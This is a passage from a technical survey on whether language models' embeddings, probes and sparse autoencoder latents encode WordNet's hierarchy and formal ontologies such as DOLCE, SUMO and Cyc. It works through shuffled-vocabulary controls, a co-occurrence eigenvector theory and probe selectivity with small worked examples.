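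Whitening fixes the total amount of similarity in the vocabulary but not which words are similar, so some of what the model has learned can survive it. If all the whitened vectors have the same length, the squared cosines between a token and all the others add up to about 124 on average (256,000 divided by 2,048, minus 1 for the token itself). Random vectors spread this total evenly across the other tokens. In a trained model, "dog" could have a cosine of 0.5 with 100 other animal words, and those squared cosines would add up to only 25 of the 124.

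### A hierarchy of six tokens

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose whitened vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. They declare that *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and that *d*, *e* and *f* are "rubes". They then divide the bleggs into three kinds with one token each, so that *a* is a "lant", *b* a "nant" and *c* a "blip". By Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the members of a category must have a projection of 1 on its vector, so the vector for blegg is the average of its three tokens:

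*v*(blegg) = ( *a* + *b* + *c* ) / 3

*v*(lant) = *a*

The dot product of *v*(blegg) with *v*(lant) is 1/3. The dot product of *v*(blegg) with itself is 3 × 1/9, which is also 1/3. Therefore

*v*(blegg) · ( *v*(lant) − *v*(blegg) ) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The step from blegg to lant is exactly perpendicular to the vector for blegg, although the categories mean nothing. The vector for blegg is also perpendicular to the difference between lant and nant, as Park and colleagues' theorems require of a real hierarchy. The post gives the vector for blegg as *a* + *b* + *c*, without dividing by three. The dot product of the step and that vector would then be 1 − 3 = −2 instead of zero, but the argument works after dividing by three.

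The cosine between blegg and the step to lant is zero because the two categories share a token. Golechha and colleagues summarise the problem by saying that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal, but that doesn't quite explain the zero. If the vectors for blegg and lant were themselves perpendicular and equally long, the cosine would be about −0.71. Park and colleagues got values far from 0 when they swapped in a random parent because a random parent usually shares few words with the child. A nonsense hierarchy would pass that control too, so the control doesn't answer the objection.

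### What the shuffled vocabulary shows

Park replied to the first post, agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and pointed to a new version of the paper that included them. The most informative baseline tests words that were not used to estimate the category's vector.

In the six-token example, suppose we estimate the vector for blegg from *a* and *b* alone, which gives (*a* + *b*)/2. The projection of *c* on this vector is 0, so we can't use the vector to identify *c* as a blegg. The invented category therefore fails the test on held-out words, even though it passes the perpendicularity test.

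A real category can pass both even if its members are only slightly alike. Suppose that all the word vectors have the same length, that any two words in the category have a cosine of *c*, and that we average *N* of them. The projection of a new member on the result is

*p* = *c* / ( *c* + (1 − *c*)/*N* )

With 100 words and a cosine of 0.1, *p* is about 0.92. With a cosine of 0, *p* is 0 however many words we average. Park and colleagues' held-out words projected near 1 with Gemma's real vectors but near 0 with shuffled ones. Whitening and high dimension can't explain this difference, because the shuffled vocabulary has the same whitened vectors in the same number of dimensions.

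With a separate 70% sample of words for each category, the steps stayed perpendicular only for the real vectors. This looks like separate evidence for a hierarchy, but it mostly repeats the result on held-out words. On average, 70% of the child's words are also in the parent's sample, and their projection on the parent's vector is about 1. The other 30% are new to the parent and have a projection of *p*. If we treat each category's vector as the average of its words, then

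*v*(parent) · ( *v*(child) − *v*(parent) ) = −0.3 × (1 − *p*) × ‖*v*(parent)‖²

For shuffled words, *p* is 0 and the cosine is negative. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, it is about −0.24, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found. For real words, *p* is near 1 and the cosine is near 0. This calculation treats their estimator as a plain average, a simplification they also use to explain their results. The perpendicular steps therefore mainly show that the child's words belong with the parent's, which makes them weaker evidence for a hierarchy than they first appear.

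The similarity between siblings is better evidence. Mammal and bird share hardly any words, so the overlap between lists can't make their vectors similar.

| Finding in Gemma 2B | Still there after shuffling? |
|---|---|
| Words used to estimate a category's vector project near 1 | Yes |
| Held-out words project near 1 | No, they fall to about 0 |
| The step to the child is perpendicular to the parent, using all words | Yes |
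| The same, with a separate sample for each category | No, the cosine is about −0.2 |
| Parents and children have similar vectors | Yes |
| Siblings have similar vectors | No |

The findings that disappear after shuffling depend on which word has which vector. They show that many WordNet categories can be decoded from Gemma's vectors and that related categories lie closer together. But the objection holds for the plots of animals. As a reader of Golechha and colleagues' post pointed out, each plot shows the same words that defined its axes, so it would look much the same for any category. Park and colleagues also used all the words to estimate the vectors in their calculation of how moving from plant to animal changes the odds, so that calculation has the same problem.

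The simplices are also uninformative by themselves, since any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, but their size may mean something. Another reader repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but smaller ones than for the animals. This would be expected if animal words have something in common, because averaging shortens similar vectors less than unrelated ones. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length is a tenth as long as each of them, but if every pair has a cosine of 0.1, the average is about a third as long.

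Golechha and colleagues expected words for joy to have negative projections on the sadness vector, since joy and sadness are opposites, but the projections were scattered around zero. Park replied that their plot left out the vector for joy. Using the same word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors, so the two aren't perpendicular. A positive cosine makes sense in a taxonomy, where joy and sadness are siblings under emotion. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to make a model more joyful by subtracting sadness, which was part of Golechha and colleagues' complaint.

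### Words that appear together

The shuffled control shows that Gemma's vectors reflect something about the words, but not whether they reflect the is-a relation. Nava and Wyart propose a simpler explanation, that the vectors reflect which words appear together. Articles about birds tend to mention animals, and they mention fish more often than furniture. If words that are close in WordNet tend to appear together, a system that learns only these co-occurrences might end up with WordNet's geometry.

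To measure this, they counted pairs of nouns in English Wikipedia that were at most 16 nouns apart, giving more weight to closer pairs. For words *i* and *j* they then computed

*M*ᵢⱼ = ( *P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ ) / ½( *P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ )

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what it would be if the words were unrelated. *M* is 0 when the pair is exactly as common as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. On average, *M* fell quickly with the number of is-a links between the words, and this curve fitted it well:

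*f*(*d*) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 *d*)

The last column of the table converts these averages back into frequencies.

| Links apart | Example | *f* | Frequency of the pair compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

Beyond two links the effect is tiny, and individual pairs vary widely around the average. Nava and Wyart ignore this variation in their theory. They assume that *M* depends only on the number of links, is always positive, and always falls as that number grows.

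The link to geometry comes from word2vec, a much simpler system than a language model, which learns one vector per word from the words around it. Earlier researchers showed that word2vec's training is approximately a search for vectors whose dot products equal the entries of *M*. The arrangement of the vectors can therefore be calculated from the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector here is a list with one number per word, and multiplying it by *M* gives the same list times a constant, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, and its eigenvalue measures how widely the words spread along that coordinate.

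Nava and Wyart prove their main theorem for a tree in which every word has exactly two words below it, down to some fixed depth. Some of the eigenvectors give the same number to all words at the same depth. Each of the others contrasts the two branches below one word and is zero everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of all belongs to an eigenvector of the first kind, whose numbers are all positive. For the contrasts, the largest eigenvalue of a split higher up the tree is at least as large as that of any split lower down:

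λ(height *L*) ≥ λ(height *L* − 1) ≥ … ≥ λ(height 1)

The vectors therefore separate broad categories more strongly than narrow ones. The proof relies on symmetry, since swapping the two branches below a word changes no distances. As a result, a contrast between the two branches cancels out for every word outside those branches.

### An organism tree with seven words

Their example puts plant and animal under organism, flower and tree under plant, and bird and fish under animal. For the split between bird and fish, take a list with +1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the rest. Multiplying by *M* gives bird

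*f*(0) − *f*(2) = 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80

Animal is one link from both, so it gets *f*(1) − *f*(1) = 0. The other words are also equally far from both, so they get 0 too. The list is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80.

For the split between animals and plants, the right list has +1 for animal and +0.87 for bird and fish, with the same numbers negative on the plant side. Multiplying by *M* gives animal

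[ *f*(0) − *f*(2) ] + 2 × 0.87 × [ *f*(1) − *f*(3) ] = 1.80 + 0.91 = 2.71

The first term is the same as for bird and fish. The second comes from the words lower in the taxonomy, which reinforce the broader split and give it the larger eigenvalue.

| Word | All words | Animal or plant | Bird or fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| plant | 0.97 | −1 | 0 |
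| bird | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1 |
| fish | 0.59 | 0.87 | −1 |
| flower | 0.59 | −0.87 | 0 |
| tree | 0.59 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **Eigenvalue** | 3.47 | 2.71 | 1.80 |

The split between flower and tree also has an eigenvalue of 1.80. Because of this tie, any mixture of the two lower splits is also an eigenvector, so a researcher who computes eigenvectors from real data may get a mixture instead of a clean contrast between bird and fish.

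### The tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. To avoid the problem of ties, they compared the space spanned by the theory's first *k* eigenvectors with the space spanned by the data's first *k*. The score is 1 if the spaces are identical and *k*/15 on average if they are unrelated. Vectors computed from the Wikipedia counts and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both scored well above a shuffled vocabulary, for trees under "organism" and under "cognition". Both also beat a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their positions within the tree.

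Gemma's vectors still matched the theory when Nava and Wyart centred them without whitening. This broader pattern therefore holds up better against the first objection than the perpendicular steps that Park and colleagues reported, which vanish without whitening. The pattern was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, though still stronger than in the controls. That test used only one layer of each model, and its inputs were single names such as "Sea Turtle" with no surrounding sentence.

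The choice of words made the task easier. Nava and Wyart started with 17,566 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, then matched each WordNet sense with the word that most clearly stands for it. This left 11,735 pairs of word and sense, with no word standing for two senses. They also gave every synset a single parent, the one on the longest path from the root, so "dog" would lose its link to domestic animal. The tests therefore leave out ambiguous words and overlapping categories, two of the places where a model seems most likely to depart from a tree. Only 21 starting words had enough words below them for a tree of 15. For trees of seven words, 144 did, and most of those trees still beat the stricter control.

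Nava and Wyart repeated Park and colleagues' tests on vectors computed from the curve *f*. Again, the steps from parent to child were close to perpendicular to the parent, and held-out words projected more strongly on their category than random words did, though with more scatter than in Gemma. They conclude that these patterns needn't come from a hierarchy-specific mechanism in the model.

This last experiment shows that a smooth fall in co-occurrence would be enough to produce Park and colleagues' results. It is weaker evidence about text, because the vectors came from *f* and the distances in WordNet. The hierarchy was therefore there from the start, and only the two numbers in the curve came from Wikipedia. Running the same tests on vectors from the raw Wikipedia counts, with all their variation, would be more convincing.

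### Does the origin matter?

A statistical origin doesn't count against a match in the decodable or hierarchical sense, because a language model learns from text and any taxonomy it has must come from patterns in text. This origin also suggests that the match will be good for categories that people write about together. It will probably be worse for WordNet's "chordate", which is near the top of the animal branch, because few writers outside zoology mention chordates and dogs in the same passage.

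Co-occurrence also links words that are far apart in WordNet. "Dog" and "leash" often appear together, though one is an animal and the other an artifact. Nava and Wyart suggest that several attributes affect which words a word appears with, including its place in the hierarchy, gender and geographical location. If so, WordNet's tree is one of several patterns in a model's vectors. That fits the view that models have their own categories about as well as the view that they learn ours.

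The theory may also match Gemma's geometry without explaining it. It covers word2vec, and Nava and Wyart say that extending it to the training of language models remains a challenge. Training a model to predict the next token favors similar vectors for words that can fill the same gap, such as "goat" and "parrot". Such words often appear near each other too, but "dog" and "leash" appear together and can rarely replace each other. Pairs like this could help to show whether the geometry comes from which words appear together or from which words can replace each other.

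If the geometry comes from word statistics, that matters more for the claim that models use the taxonomy. Word2vec's vectors have the same geometry, and word2vec doesn't answer questions or draw conclusions. So finding the geometry in Gemma is not evidence that Gemma reasons with is-a relations, although it may. Interventions in the middle layers, like those of Sakata and colleagues, are better evidence of whether it does.

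Co-occurrence also lacks the direction of the is-a relation. The count of how often "bird" and "animal" appear near each other is the same whichever word you start from, and so is the number of links between them in the tree. General words have more close neighbours in the tree, but that only hints at which word is the more general one. WordNet's is-a link runs one way, so a program can infer that every bird is an animal without inferring that every animal is a bird. A model that knows the first is true and the second is false must have learned something that these counts don't contain.

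## Whether probes find the categories of formal ontologies

Formal ontologies consist largely of one-way rules like "every bird is an animal". Researchers mostly use probes to test whether a model's activations are consistent with such rules, or at least contain the categories the rules mention. Probes have found traces of DOLCE's top categories and much of WordNet's hierarchy in models from around 2019. Newer models do worse than one might expect, partly because the tests have become stricter. SUMO and Cyc seem to be untested.

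### What a probe's score can show

As Michael and colleagues pointed out, researchers can probe for any category that somebody has labelled. This includes meaningless categories, because a probe with enough parameters can learn each word's label separately.

Suppose we train a probe to identify which of four words name animals, then test it on new sentences containing the same words. As a control, we toss a coin for each word and train a second probe to predict the results. The table shows the words' activations in two imaginary models.

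| Word | Model with four numbers | Model with one number | Animal? | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | yes | heads |
| eagle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.1 | yes | tails |
| oak | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.0 | no | heads |
| hammer | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | no | tails |

In the first model, one probe can find the animals by adding the first two numbers, and another can find the heads by adding the first and third. Both probes score 100%, so the score for animals is no evidence that the model groups animals together. In the second model, a cut-off of 0.5 also finds the animals every time. No cut-off fully separates heads from tails, and the best one classifies three words out of four correctly.

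John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks of this kind in 2019. Their measure, selectivity, is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

It is 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. A probe on real activations often has as much freedom as a probe on the first model. If each word's activation vector has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,096 words, as long as no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

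Another safeguard is to test the probe on words that were not in its training data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, in which Abhilasha Ravichander and others trained a probe on BERT to decide whether one word was a hypernym of another. The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was new, but fell below 0.60, not much better than guessing, when both words were new.

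A probe may also be detecting surface vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for a human-written taxonomy of what a request requires, such as its effect on the world. On ordinary requests, the probe scored 94%, but a classifier based only on which words occurred scored 83%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the scores fell to 60% and 39%. So the activations contained some information beyond the vocabulary, but much less than one might infer from the 94% score.

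A probe can pass all these checks and still read information that the model never uses. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to trace paths through small trees of numbered nodes, and trained probes to recover each node's depth and its distance from other nodes. To test whether the models used this information, they removed the probes' directions from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy fell sharply. On school mathematics problems, the same procedure lowered the accuracy of a chat model of that size by 34 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 6.

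They also found that probes with access to more of the activation recovered the trees better, but that deleting the extra directions affected the model less. So the most accurate probe may not be the one that finds what the model relies on. Most of these trees were artificial, and none was an ontology.

### Six categories from DOLCE

*Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2022) is the most direct test of a formal ontology. It probed BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019, for categories from the upper ontology DOLCE.

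Nobody had labelled enough text with DOLCE's categories, so Jullien and colleagues got the labels from WordNet. Earlier researchers had aligned WordNet's upper noun synsets with DOLCE and later extended the alignment to other nouns and verbs. An existing program used it to tag words in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of English. Jullien and colleagues kept six categories, took one tagged word per sentence and checked every label by hand. This gave them 460 examples of each category:

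- Socially constructed person, as in "The baby began to cry again".
- Cognitive event, such as trusting someone.
- Biological object, such as a ventricle of the heart.
- Non-agentive functional object, such as a car.
- Information object, such as the appendix of a document.
- Geographical object, such as a hemisphere.

They ran three experiments. In the first, they averaged the activations for a word and its sentence, and a probe chose among the six categories. In the second, they added a category's name to the text, and the probe judged whether it was the right one. In the third, they used only the word's activation, as computed in its sentence. For the first two, they also fine-tuned the models, training the whole network on the task instead of just a probe.

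They tested twelve models: BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each, and eight versions further trained to compare sentences. For each model, they trained 50 linear probes and 50 small neural networks of varying complexity, and reported the accuracy of the probe with the highest selectivity. The table gives the highest of these accuracies.

| Task | Guessing | Linear probe | Neural probe | Fine-tuned model |
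|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sentence, six categories | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Right category or wrong one | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Word's own activation, six categories | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.66 | not tested |

The 90% highlighted in the paper's abstract shows that the models can learn DOLCE's categories from examples, not that they already had them. The relevant evidence for that is the probes, because probing leaves the model unchanged. The probes scored 0.57 to 0.66, which is clearly better than guessing, but they made many mistakes. Comparing them with the fine-tuned models is slightly unfair, because each probe had a third as many training examples, according to the paper's figures.

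A linear probe in the third experiment had the highest selectivity, 0.37, with an accuracy of 0.62, so the activations did contain information about the categories. But in the same experiment, the neural probe on BERT's larger version had an accuracy of 0.53 and a selectivity of only 0.08. It must have reached an accuracy of about 0.45 on random labels, where guessing would give 0.17, so most of its accuracy had little to do with DOLCE.

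Further training could also make the categories harder to read. In the first experiment, the neural probe's accuracy on large RoBERTa fell from 0.57 to 0.28 after the model was trained to spot duplicate questions.

The experiments' design limits what these scores show about DOLCE as an ontology. In the paper's list of examples, the cognitive event is a verb and the rest are nouns, so grammar may have helped to separate that category. The labels came through WordNet, so a probe for biological objects is in effect a probe for a large group of synsets. Because the first and third experiments required the probe to assign exactly one category, they couldn't show whether the models represent the categories as mutually exclusive.

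### Rebuilding WordNet from pairs of words

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, tested relations between categories. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to decide from language models' vectors for two words whether the second was above the first in WordNet, either directly, as dog is above poodle, or several links up, as animal is. They tested the probe on concepts it hadn't seen in training. When they replaced the words' vectors with random ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probe couldn't do the task without the models' vectors.

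The nine models included word2vec, BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Their F1 scores, which combine missed pairs and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.77 for word2vec to 0.84 for a version of RoBERTa. Language models did only slightly better than simple word vectors.

Classifying pairs of words was easier than rebuilding a whole taxonomy. Aspillaga and colleagues made the pairs from a word, one of its hypernyms and an unrelated third word. These three words allow five wrong pairs, and four of them include the unrelated word, so a probe can reject those four without knowing which of two related words is more general. When the researchers used the probe's answers to rebuild a tree of 46 concepts, the best result, from BERT, was 49 edits away from WordNet's tree, or more than one edit per concept. Word2vec's tree was 59 edits away.

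The models did best on general concepts with many others below them, and worse the more specific the concept was. The rebuilt trees kept the main categories but got many of the finer links wrong. All nine models did poorly on WordNet's "taxonomic group", which covers biological families and genera. Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that the example sentences were the cause, because another word would often have fitted just as well.

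They also reported that linear methods failed to recover WordNet's structure, and concluded that the models don't store meaning linearly. That conclusion now looks doubtful. Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček, also in 2021, used a linear probe to predict words' depth and distance in WordNet from about 20 of BERT's dimensions, though only for words in the same sentence. The later results on Gemma and Llama are also evidence of linear structure.

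Cao and colleagues ran a stricter test on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They took nouns from 352 articles in which people had marked the WordNet sense of each word, and kept the training and test vocabularies separate. They also left out pairs from the same sentence. Their probe scored each relation between words with vectors *a* and *b* by

*z* = *a*ᵀ *W* *b*

where *W* is a matrix that the probe learns for that relation. Unlike a dot product or a distance, this score can depend on the order of the words. Suppose "robin" is (1, 0), "bird" is (0, 1), and *W* has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. Then *z* is 1 for robin followed by bird, and 0 for bird followed by robin.

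The probe had to choose among six relations and "unrelated". The table shows how far its F1 score exceeded that of a probe trained on random vectors. fastText, the baseline, gives each word a single vector regardless of context. The last column also shows the margin over random vectors, but the probe had to classify the pair correctly in both orders.

| The second word is | fastText | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, both orders |
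|---|---|---|---|
| a more general term | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| a more specific term | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| the whole | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| a part | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| a synonym | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| an opposite | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Llama's vectors contain some information about which of two words is more general, but the probe recovered it only weakly. Symmetric co-occurrence counts can't supply this information.

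Cao and colleagues also trained the probe on direct links alone, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, and tested it on longer ones, such as robin to animal. Llama's margin over random vectors stayed above 0.10 for words two to six links apart, then shrank, and was negative at nine. An older study of BERT found that when a probe classified both short links correctly, it also classified the longer one correctly about 80% of the time. That probe was also trained on long links, so it didn't need to infer them from the short ones.

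These low scores are hard to reconcile with the much better results Sakata and colleagues got for organisms in models of similar size. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Cao and colleagues' main results use only the last layer, not the middle ones. They also used a single matrix for every kind of noun, while Sakata and colleagues learned separate maps. If models have no general "is-a" mechanism, a single matrix should perform poorly.

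### SUMO and Cyc

Searches turn up no published study that trains and tests probes on SUMO's classes or Cyc's collections, though probes have attracted plenty of interest. *Holmes*, a benchmark of what language models represent about language, reviewed more than 270 probing studies. For SUMO, there is a published set of 7,269 concepts for monitoring models, *sumo-wordnet-v4*, but the list doesn't show that a model has those concepts.

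SUMO's links to WordNet provide some indirect evidence, since a probe that can decode a synset can also decode an equivalent SUMO class. Researchers could use the same links to label text with SUMO's classes, as Jullien and colleagues did with DOLCE's. But this would test only the words that SUMO and WordNet share, not the axioms that distinguish SUMO.

Cyc would be harder to test. A probe would have to separate an individual cat from the species, although people use the word "cat" for both. Researchers would also have to choose a microtheory before they could say which answers are correct.

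### Testing the rules as well as the labels

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that most probing studies train one probe per concept and report only its accuracy. This is enough to test a list of labels, but researchers testing an ontology also have to check whether the probes' answers together satisfy its axioms.

Training separate probes for dog and cat and checking whether both are ever positive for the same animal is a weak test of disjointness, because two useless probes would nearly always pass. If each is independently positive at random 2% of the time, both are positive in only 0.04% of cases, so the rule "nothing is both a dog and a cat" appears to hold 99.96% of the time. A better test would use cases where a mistake is likely, such as a cat that behaves like a dog. It would also push an activation towards cat and check whether the model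 becomes less likely to treat the animal as a dog.

Testing a probe for a role requires examples that change over time. If a story mentions a student who drops out in June, a probe for person should still give a positive result on the model's activations for her in July, but a probe for current students should give a negative one. WordNet doesn't mark roles, so its labels can't be used for this test.

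One could test inheritance with an invented word, since the model can't have memorised any facts about it. After reading "A dax is a kind of carnivore", a model that applies the hierarchy should treat a dax as an animal. A control sentence could be "A dax is a cage for carnivores", which uses much the same vocabulary but doesn't imply that a dax is an animal.

In a LessWrong post, Kaarel Hänni and five others proposed writing down the relations that a set of concepts must satisfy, then searching a model for features that satisfy them. They hoped that this would assume less about the model's internal processing than training a probe on human labels. An ontology's axioms would provide a ready-made list of relations. The post was an interim report that invited others to run the experiments.

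Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, built some rules into the probe. Their Logic Tensor Probe has a small network for each predicate, such as "is of this class" or "lives in this habitat". Each network outputs a truth value from 0 to 1, and the probe combines these values using fuzzy logic. They trained it on activations from BERT and OpenLLaMA 7B for sentences like "Gordon is a German Shepherd" and "German Shepherd is a Carnivore", then tested it on combinations such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is Carnivorous".

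On OpenLLaMA, the formula for Gordon's name and breed had an average truth value of 0.74. Adding the claim that Gordon is a carnivore didn't change this value, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0. Manigrasso and colleagues take this as evidence that deduction is possible. But the test sentence already describes Gordon as carnivorous, so the probe can read this from the text without inferring it from the breed. None of the paper's ten WordNet axioms states that two classes exclude each other, so the experiment doesn't test disjointness either.

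They also tested the probe on FrameNet, a database that describes situations, such as arriving, and the roles in them, such as the destination. One rule is that if a sentence mentions a role, the situation it belongs to must be present. With BERT's activations, the probe satisfied such rules to a degree of 0.98, but with shuffled labels it still reached 0.95. This is partly because "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so random guessing satisfies it three times out of four. A probe that hardly ever predicts A almost always satisfies it.

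The other FrameNet results showed no sign of step-by-step deduction. If the models worked out unstated situations from stated ones, the unstated ones should become readable in later layers, but on average both were easiest to read in the same layer.

### Remembering an ontology's text

A model could also answer questions about an ontology correctly because it has read the ontology or pages that quote it. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues measured this kind of memorization in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2026) by asking models for identifiers. For example, "kidney development" has the identifier GO:0001822 in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. Nobody could work out that number from the term's meaning, so a model that gives it must have seen it.

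The best model Bombieri and colleagues tested, a 2023 version of GPT-4, gave the correct identifier for 13% of the Gene Ontology's roughly 43,000 concepts. It was correct for 37% of a selection of disease codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, and for only 1% of the concepts in an anatomy ontology. Its accuracy closely tracked the number of web pages that contained both a concept's name and its identifier. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned the identifiers from scattered mentions in other texts, rather than from the ontologies or in addition to them.

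This kind of memory is separate from having activations organised like the ontology. A model could recall that kidney development is GO:0001822 without placing it under organ development, or place it correctly without recalling the identifier. Multiple-choice tests such as *OntoURL* (2025), which includes a question on the superclass of "regulation of leukocyte differentiation", come closer to testing the hierarchy, but a model could have memorised those answers too. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing concepts whose identifiers and definitions a model can't recall, then checking whether its activations still place them where the ontology does.

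## Whether sparse autoencoder features match ontology entries and their hierarchy

If one sparse autoencoder latent were active on every carnivore and nothing else, it would be much better evidence of a one-to-one match than a successful probe, because the autoencoder was not given a list of carnivores.

Researchers have found latents that correspond closely to particular ontology entries, but they have rarely counted how many such latents there are. They have had less success finding the ontology's hierarchy in the latents, partly because training an autoencoder tends to damage it.

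### Matching entries by their latents

The most extensive evidence comes from a practical problem. Two databases often contain the same category under different names, such as "trainstation" in one and "RailwayStation" in another, and anyone who wants to merge them has to find the pairs. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, did this by comparing latents. They had Gemma 2 9B read each entry with some context from its own database, and recorded which of 131,072 latents were active on the entry's name. They then multiplied each latent's value by a weight that favours rare latents:

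weight = log [ *N* / (1 + *n*) ]

Here *N* is the number of entries in the collection and *n* is the number on which the latent is active. If the result is negative, the weight is zero. Among 1,000 entries, a latent active on all of them gets a weight of 0, one active on 500 gets 0.69, and one active on three gets 5.5. The two entries whose weighted lists have the highest cosine similarity count as a match.

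For the train stations, two latents for railroads and stations supplied 93% of the similarity. When Yang and colleagues compared raw activations, the right answer ranked fifth and an entry for car engines ranked first. Across ontologies and similar databases, latents that are active on fewer than one in a thousand tokens of ordinary text supplied 87% to 94% of the similarity in correct matches. Usually one or two latents supplied most of the similarity.

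The weighting accounts for much of the apparent match between single latents and categories. The weights multiply the values in both lists, so at equal activity the latent with a weight of 5.5 counts about 64 times as much as the one with 0.69. Without the weights, latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens supplied 56% to 91% of the similarity, depending on the task. One of them, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens.

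A latent that two entries share also may not represent their category. The Chinese term for "fee" matched "fee for conference" mainly through a latent for "fees and payment structures", which sounds more like a topic than a class. The Chinese term for "has first name" wrongly matched "has name" because the same latent, for variable names in programming code, contributed most to both comparisons.

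Yang and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives, including a dictionary of random directions with the same weighting. The score in the table is 1 if the right entry always comes first, and each time the right entry comes second it contributes one half.

| Task | Overlap in the text | Raw activations | Random dictionary | Learned latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia (general categories) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
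| YAGO to Wikidata (general categories) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Chinese to English conference terms | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The general categories are an easy test, since comparing the text alone gets most of them right. The Chinese terms are a better test because they share no spelling with the English ones. On these terms, the learned latents clearly beat the random dictionary, but raw activations did as well as the latents (0.76) once the researchers removed the direction that all the entries share most strongly. The activations therefore contain the information needed to match the entries, but the result doesn't show that the model stores it in units the size of an ontology entry.

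O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to filter out latents that respond to a text's language rather than its concept. They described classes from a set of small ontologies about academic conferences in English, then machine-translated the descriptions into French and Chinese. They kept only the latents that were active on both the English description and its translation, and averaged their values. They then checked whether the classes with similar averages were the ones people had marked as equivalent, using 174 such pairs.

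With short descriptions, the correlation rose from 0.09 for English alone to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. With longer ones, it was 0.18 for English alone, 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese. These correlations are modest and come from a small dataset. For one ontology's class "Author", the three latents that survived averaging with Chinese have automatic labels about the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". Either the labels are wrong, or none of these latents stands for authors and the method aligns classes through a shared pattern of activity, without any single latent that matches a class.

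### A count for images

The only direct count of latents that fit WordNet synsets comes from a vision model. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a vector. They used ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each class is a WordNet synset, so WordNet also supplies the more general categories above it.

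For each latent, they listed the classes on which it was active and found the most specific synset that contains them all. They then computed

coverage = (classes on which the latent is active) / (classes under that synset)

Including a stray class lowers a latent's coverage much more than leaving one out. Suppose ImageNet has two classes of whale and a latent is active on both. Its coverage is 2/2, or 1. If the latent is also active on one kind of shark, the synset has to be general enough to include sharks and whales. If that synset contains 300 classes, coverage drops to 3/300, or 0.01. A latent that is active on 49 of 50 dog breeds still scores 0.98.

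| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Individual numbers in DINOv2's activations | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The latents did far better than either baseline, though fewer than one in a thousand had nearly complete coverage. That share is low partly because few latents were active at all in the early layers. In layer 36, one of the last, 90 of the 12,288 latents (about 0.7%) had perfect coverage of more than one class, including latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. This count leaves out latents that are active on only one class, because they automatically score 1.

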